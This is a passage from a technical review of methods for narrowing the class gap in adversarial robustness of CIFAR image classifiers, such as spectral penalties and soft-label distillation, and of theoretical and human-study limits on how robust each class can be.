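The spectral norm is higher when a class's errors all go to one other class. Suppose a network misclassifies 80% of cats under attack and makes no other errors. If it labels all of those cats as dogs, the spectral norm is 0.80. If it spreads them evenly over the nine other classes, the norm is 0.27. The penalty is therefore largest for similar pairs, although training can also reduce it by spreading the same number of errors over more classes.

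Error counts don't change smoothly with the network's weights, so they provide no gradient. Jin and colleagues replace each count with an average loss over the relevant images and multiply it by how much the spectral norm would change if the count changed. This effectively weights each kind of confusion, such as cat to dog, instead of each class. The method resembles the confusion penalty that failed for Benz and colleagues, who give too few details for a close comparison.

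Jin and colleagues tested their penalty and several earlier methods by training a PreAct ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10. Every method in the table builds on TRADES. Accuracies are in percent, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, weakest class | Robust, average | Robust, weakest class | Change in the other nine, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
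| TRADES | 82.5 | 66.1 | 49.1 | 20.7 | – |
| CFA | 80.4 | 66.2 | 50.1 | 26.5 | +0.5 |
| WAT | 80.4 | 66.0 | 46.2 | 30.7 | −4.3 |
| FAAL | 81.6 | 68.9 | 48.5 | 33.6 | −2.1 |
| Spectral penalty, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 82.9 | 69.7 | 49.7 | 34.9 | −0.8 |

The spectral penalty narrows the class gap from 28.4 to 14.8 points without lowering the average. FAAL is nearly as good for the weakest class but loses slightly more accuracy. FAAL also works with PGD adversarial training, where it raised robust accuracy from 12.9% to 33.7% for the weakest class and from 47.4% to 49.1% on average, while lowering clean accuracy by 0.5 points.

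Both methods can also repair a trained network quickly. Two extra epochs with the spectral penalty raised a larger TRADES network's weakest class from 23.2% to 36.3% and the network's average from 52.5% to 53.5%. The comparison doesn't include two extra epochs of plain training, so the penalty may not be the reason for the higher average. On a network trained with a stronger form of TRADES, the penalty raised the weakest class from 25.8% to 37.0% but lowered the average from 56.2% to 54.7%.

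The gains were smaller for networks trained with a million additional computer-generated images. One such network started with an average robust accuracy of 61.0%, and 33.8% on its weakest class. With the penalty at $\gamma = 0.1$, the average fell to 60.5%, the weakest class rose to 37.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. The extra images had already made the weakest class about as robust as the best methods make it without them, but they had also raised the average, so the gap was still 27 points. The penalty reduced it to 23.

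### Sharper labels for weak classes

The methods described so far change how much each class counts or how strongly it is attacked during training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the labels, making them sharper for weak classes and softer for strong ones so that training puts more weight on the weak classes.

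A simple experiment supports the idea. Zhao and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 with labels that gave 20% of the probability to the wrong classes. They then lowered that share to 5% for hard classes and raised it to 35% for easy ones. Under PGD, the robust accuracy of the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. Average robust accuracy hardly changed (52.1% against 52.4%).

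The full method, ABSLD, takes its soft labels from a larger robust teacher network and adjusts their sharpness with a temperature $T$ for each class. It divides the teacher's scores by $T$ before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a cat picture 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for frog at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ the label becomes 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at $T = 2$ it becomes 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. After each epoch, ABSLD lowers the temperature for classes whose loss is above average and raises it for the others. It uses separate temperatures for clean and attacked images.

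Soft labels seem to help a network keep features that similar classes share, so sharpening them for the vulnerable classes could do some harm. ABSLD also softens the labels of strong classes, and average accuracy fell slightly overall. The fairest comparison is with RSLAD, the distillation method that ABSLD extends. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| | RSLAD | ABSLD | Difference in points |
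|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, average | 82.9 | 83.0 | +0.1 |
| Clean, weakest class | 66.3 | 68.1 | +1.8 |
| PGD, average | 54.0 | 54.5 | +0.5 |
| PGD, weakest class | 28.5 | 36.5 | +8.0 |
| AutoAttack, average | 51.3 | 50.3 | −1.0 |
| AutoAttack, weakest class | 25.5 | 31.0 | +5.5 |

The method does not seem to lower average accuracy under PGD, but under AutoAttack it lowers the average by a point and the weakest class gains less. On a MobileNet-v2, a network designed for phones, the weakest class gains 6.4 points under AutoAttack and the average falls by 2.0.

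Zhao and colleagues also found that ABSLD had smaller differences in loss between training and test images than methods that reweight classes or change their radius. If that holds, its adjustments should carry over better to new images, which was the problem Jin and colleagues raised. But soft labels reduce overfitting in general, so the smaller differences may not come from adjusting the labels class by class.

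### Why do the gains differ between tests?

A method's measured benefit depends heavily on who tests it. Lee and colleagues found that DAFA raised accuracy on the weakest class by 9.2 points over TRADES. When Zhao and colleagues tested both methods with AutoAttack, the gain was only 3.1 points, from 25.9% to 29.0%, with almost no change in the average.

DAFA did about equally well in both tests, so the difference comes mostly from TRADES. Robust accuracy on the weakest class varies more than the average and can change by several points from one epoch to the next. Lee and colleagues averaged the last five epochs, while Zhao and colleagues chose, for every method, the epoch with the best combination of average and weakest-class robust accuracy. That choice alone may have raised TRADES's weakest-class accuracy by 4 or 5 points. Part of the special methods' gain may therefore be achievable without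 them, by saving the network at a good epoch.

The network matters as well. FRL reached 25.8% on the weakest class in Lee and colleagues' tests and 28.1% in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but 35.4% when Jin and colleagues applied it to a larger network. All these tests used strong attacks, so differences between the attacks are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

With 1,000 test images per class, a robust accuracy of 30% on CIFAR-10 has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The 1.3-point difference between FAAL and the spectral penalty could therefore easily be chance, especially as Jin and colleagues report each method's best result without its variation between training runs. The 14-point difference between TRADES and the spectral penalty is too large to be chance.

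### Datasets with many classes

On CIFAR-100, the methods barely help the weakest class. DAFA raised its robust accuracy from 1.3% to 2.3%, while average robust accuracy fell from 25.6% to 25.1% and clean accuracy from 58.3% to 58.1%. Each class has 100 test images, so DAFA's gain amounts to one more image classified correctly. FRL, CFA and WAT reached between 1.7% and 1.9%, and BAT fell to 0.2%. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the spectral penalty raised robust accuracy from 1% to 4% for the weakest class and from 23.6% to 24.9% on average.

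The accuracy of the weakest of 100 classes is also a harsh measure, because some class is bound to score low by chance. Zhao and colleagues instead average the ten weakest classes. Switching from RSLAD to ABSLD raised this figure from 3.7% to 5.6% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, while the average over all classes fell from 26.5% to 25.4% and clean accuracy from 57.9% to 56.8%. With a MobileNet-v2, the figure for the ten weakest classes doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%, and the overall average fell from 26.3% to 24.6%. The weak classes had a larger relative gain than on CIFAR-10 but gained far fewer percentage points, and each point gained came with a larger loss of overall accuracy.

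Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, is harder still. Jin and colleagues started with a network trained on 50 million generated images. It correctly classified 31.3% of attacked test images overall, but none in its weakest class. Their penalty raised accuracy in the weakest class to 4% and lowered the average to 31.1%.

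## Could a perfect classifier protect all classes equally?

On CIFAR-10, a perfect classifier could probably protect all classes almost equally at the usual limit of 8/255. Photographs of different classes, including cats and dogs, are much farther apart than an attacker can move them, so the known data don't rule out a classifier that classifies them all correctly. But an attack within the limit can make some pictures look like another class to people as well. Similar classes probably have more of these pictures, though they seem too few to explain most of the class gap.

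### How far apart are the classes?

Suppose a photograph of a horse and a photograph of a camel differ by at most 14 steps in any colour value, and an attacker can change each value by up to 8. The attacker can turn either photograph into the picture halfway between them, since that takes at most 7 steps. A classifier can give that picture only one label, so it must be wrong about one of the two animals. To rule this out, the photographs have to be more than twice the attacker's limit apart, or $2\varepsilon$, which is 16 steps on CIFAR-10.

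Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four datasets. The table gives the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance they found between two images of different classes, with colour values scaled between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Usual $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | Two training images | A test image and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
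| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

(For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, the figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.)

On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 54 steps apart, more than three times the 16 steps required. Even the most similar training images of a cat and a dog are therefore at least that far apart.

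Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier exists whenever all possible images of different classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. Let $\mathcal{X}_i$ be the set of all images that belong to class $i$, whether or not anyone has photographed them. The classifier picks the class with the nearest member:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i\, \text{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}_i)$$

An attacked cat picture is at most 8 steps from the original. If every dog is at least 54 steps from the original, every dog is at least 46 steps from the attacked picture. The attacked picture is therefore still closer to the original cat than to any dog, so the classifier would still label it "cat". The same argument works for all ten classes, so clean and robust accuracy would both be 100%, with no gap between classes.

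### Why is separation not enough?

The classifier in the proof requires every possible image of a cat or dog, while a real one has only its training images. A new photograph of a cat may be 56 steps from the nearest training dog and 70 steps from the nearest training cat. Picking the class of the nearest training image would then label the cat a dog, even without an attack.

The $\ell_\infty$ distance also makes separation easy to achieve, because two photographs are far apart if even one pixel differs greatly. If someone shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10 at random, images with different labels would probably still be well separated, apart from near-copies. The proof would still apply, but no training method could predict the shuffled labels of new images. Separation therefore shows only that the labels don't contradict each other within the attacker's reach, not that a network can learn them.

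Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect robustness on all images. A larger collection might contain a photograph of a cat and one of a dog that are much closer to each other. They argue that such pairs must be rare, since none appeared between the test and training sets, so high accuracy and robustness on the test sets should be possible. They also built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

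They blame the remaining errors on training. Adversarial training, TRADES and a third robust method all produced networks that did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and the third method and improved their accuracy under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and stresses the amount of training data. This fits the earlier finding that networks trained with extra images do better on their weakest class.

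### How many errors are unavoidable?

When some images of different classes are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, a perfect score is impossible, but we can calculate the best possible one. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) does this by matching images across two classes. Here is an example with two horses and two camels, using invented distances in colour steps.

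| | Camel 1 | Camel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horse 1 | 12 | 40 |
| Horse 2 | 14 | 50 |

At a limit of 8, an attacker can make two images identical if they are at most 16 steps apart. Camel 1 therefore conflicts with both horses, and camel 2 with neither. A classifier can't get both images in a conflicting pair right, so its error is at least one in four. It can reach that minimum by getting only camel 1 wrong, because both conflicts involve camel 1.

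With thousands of images, the answer is harder to see, so a computer pairs each horse with a different camel in the way that produces the most conflicts. Each conflicting pair costs at least one error. If $C$ is the share of pairs that don't conflict in this matching, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\frac{1 - C}{2}$$

In the example, only one of the two pairs can conflict, because camel 1 can be used only once. So $C = 1/2$, and the formula gives 1/4. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that there is always a classifier that reaches this rate.

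The best classifier in this example makes no errors on horses and gets half of the camels wrong. Making the two error rates equal would add errors on horses and raise the average error rate. So if real classes did conflict, even a perfect classifier might not be able to combine the lowest average error rate with equal protection.

CIFAR-10 shows no sign of such conflicts at the usual limit. Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes (cat and horse, in the dataset's usual numbering). For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the lowest possible error stayed at zero until the limit reached about 0.2, or 51/255. They report similar results for other pairs of classes. For $\ell_2$ attacks, an adversarially trained network had a higher error than the lowest possible, and its training no longer converged above a limit of 1.5.

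A bound of zero only means that this sample contains no conflicts. With more photographs, some pairs would be closer together and the bound could rise, probably first for similar classes.

The result is different if the classes overlap. For two normal distributions with the same spread, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that no classifier can do better than the best straight boundary. The robust errors in the earlier bell-curve example, which were much higher for the close pair than for the distant one, are therefore the lowest possible. If real cats and dogs overlapped like the close pair, even a perfect classifier would be weaker on them than on trucks. The measured distances suggest that cats and dogs don't overlap like this, at least among the photographs in the dataset.

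### When should the answer change?

All these calculations assume that a picture of a horse still shows a horse after the attack. If the attacker has turned it into a picture of a camel, a classifier that still answers "horse" counts as robust but is wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "invariance adversarial example" for a picture whose true class has changed while the model's answer has stayed the same.

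They define $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that turns image $x$ into an image of another class, as people would judge it. A model that is robust to changes larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ must misclassify some images near $x$. A model that is robust only to smaller changes may still fail on larger ones that leave the class intact, such as a slight shift of the whole image.

A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as classifying images perfectly. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

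To see whether real models are too insensitive, Tramèr and colleagues tried to turn MNIST digits into other digits. Their program looked for the most similar image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and made the original more like it within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. They showed the results to 40 people and counted a change as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

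At a limit of 0.4 on the 0–1 scale, 37% of the automatic changes and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. The researchers tested these digits on a model mathematically proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at that limit. The model gave the original label to 96% of the automatic examples but agreed with people on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when people no longer saw the original digit.

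Models trained with larger perturbation limits agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped somewhat, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

This problem should be worst for similar classes, because $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is smaller when another class is close. If it takes 12 steps to turn a certain horse into a convincing camel and 40 to turn it into a truck, a training radius of 16 is small enough for trucks but too large for camels. Fair Robust Learning raises the training radius to as much as 16/255 for classes that are easy to attack, which probably have the least room for a larger radius. Some of the robustness it adds may therefore consist of keeping the original label on images that now look like another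 class. Standard tests can't detect this, because they always count the original label as correct.

The MNIST changes were more than ten times as large as the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, so the results don't carry over directly. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people, and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether 8/255 is ever enough to do either.

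### Do attacks at 8/255 fool people?

They sometimes do, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a very robust CIFAR-10 network, with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and collected the 2,629 attacked test images it misclassified. Three people labelled each image and said how confident they were, then labelled the unaltered versions.

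The researchers assume that people would get all the other 7,371 attacked images right, which puts average human accuracy on the full test set at 90.5%. This means people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so the attack made the pictures harder to recognise. But people also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong, so not all their mistakes were due to the attack.

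Bartoldson and colleagues then separated the images that had lost their original class from those that were only difficult. They also had GPT-4 label the attacked images, and counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers were right, or if one person was right with high confidence. This left 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, such as a horse that now looked like a dog, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The other 61% showed no clear object.

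The study is limited because all three participants belonged to the research team and knew that the images had been attacked. The attack also targeted the network, so one designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further. On the other hand, 32 by 32 pixel images are hard to recognise even before an attack, and people might do better with sharper ones.

It is also uncertain whether attacks on less robust networks produce as many invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that images made to attack a robust network fool people more easily. An attack can often fool a less robust network with changes that mean nothing to people, but it may have to alter what the picture shows to fool a robust one.

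The researchers don't give human error rates for individual classes, but they list the true class and the network's answer for 15 example images, some valid and some invalid. Thirteen of the images are animals, and in 14 of the 15 the network mistook an animal for another animal or a vehicle for another vehicle. The researchers picked these images as illustrations, so the images show only that the confusions look familiar.

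The same group estimated how robust networks could become with unlimited resources. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the loss under attack, $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, which leaves $E$. For generated images of perfect quality, they estimated $E$ at 0.48, which they converted to an accuracy of about 90%. A second formula gave 0.52, or about 87% accuracy.

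The striking agreement with human accuracy could be a coincidence, because the formulas extrapolate far beyond the best network's 74% and describe only one family of networks trained by one method. With a different method, accuracy might level off at another value. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy with this method would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

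### What if people can't tell two pictures apart?

*Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) considers pairs of pictures that people can't tell apart but a classifier labels differently, whereas an invalid image looks different from the original. In one pair that looks identical to most people, a network labels one picture a tabby and the other a Persian cat. Kamberov calls such pictures adversarial Doppelgängers and defines them by what people can distinguish instead of by a limit on how much the pixels differ.

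In some classification problems, adversarial examples are unavoidable. For example, a series of pictures could begin with a horse and end with a camel, with each picture indistinguishable from the next. However it is trained, a classifier that gets both ends right has to switch from "horse" to "camel" somewhere in the series, so it will give different labels to two pictures that look the same.

Kamberov's test for this puts two pictures in the same group if a chain of pictures connects them, each indistinguishable from the next. A classifier with $m$ classes can avoid Doppelgängers only if there are at least $m$ separate groups. If there are, the problem is "well defined", and a suitable classifier gives every picture in a group the same label.

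The result depends on which pictures count as possible inputs. If every combination of pixels counts, a slow fade also connects a horse with a truck, so no classifier could pass the test. If only real photographs count, the chain from horse to truck probably breaks, because nothing in the world is halfway between them. Similar classes are still more at risk, because a distant or blurred animal might be a horse or a camel, and enough such photographs could link the two classes.

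Kamberov shows that, for well-defined problems, this kind of robustness doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Some classifiers are wrong only on pictures that have an indistinguishable twin with a different label. Making such a classifier more robust is the same as making it more accurate. Low accuracy, however, can make a classifier less robust. Suppose every horse picture is indistinguishable from at least a tenth of all horse pictures. If a classifier recognises less than a tenth of the horses, every horse it gets right has a twin that it gets wrong, because it gets too few right to include all the twins.

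These results show what is possible, but Kamberov doesn't measure how often real cats and dogs are linked in this way. The results also don't set a limit at 8/255, since people can easily see some changes of that size.

### How much of the gap could the data excuse?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 75.3% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. This model uses the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' network. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that a different kind of network has nearly the same robust accuracy, 75.0%, and a higher clean accuracy, 95.8%.

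The leading model gets about 25% of attacked images wrong. In the study with people, invalid images made up 7.3% of the test set, and people got an estimated 9.5% of all attacked images wrong. If similar figures hold for the leading model, the images themselves could account for 7 to 10 of the 25 percentage points. The other 15 to 18 would come from images that people can still recognise, so they would be a shortcoming of current training.

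It is harder to tell how much of the class gap comes from invalid images, because nobody has published their share in each class. A rough estimate can be made from one of the networks that Jin and colleagues trained on extra generated images. It had 61.0% robust accuracy on average and 33.8% on its weakest class, a gap of 27 points. If 7.3% of all test images are invalid for this network too, and they are spread over the classes in proportion to its errors, about 12% of the weakest class's images would be invalid. That is 5 points more than the average, so invalid images would account for 5 of the 27 points.

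The true figure could be higher if an attack can turn a cat into a convincing dog much more easily than it can make a truck look like something else. But invalid images could explain the whole gap only if they made up about 34% of the weakest class, which would mean that nearly half of all invalid images came from that class.

Training results also suggest that much of the gap doesn't come from the data. With the same training images and network, the spectral penalty raised the weakest class by 14 points without lowering the average, so those errors were avoidable and the method didn't just move them to other classes. The most direct test for the rest of the gap would be to sort Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 invalid images by their original class.
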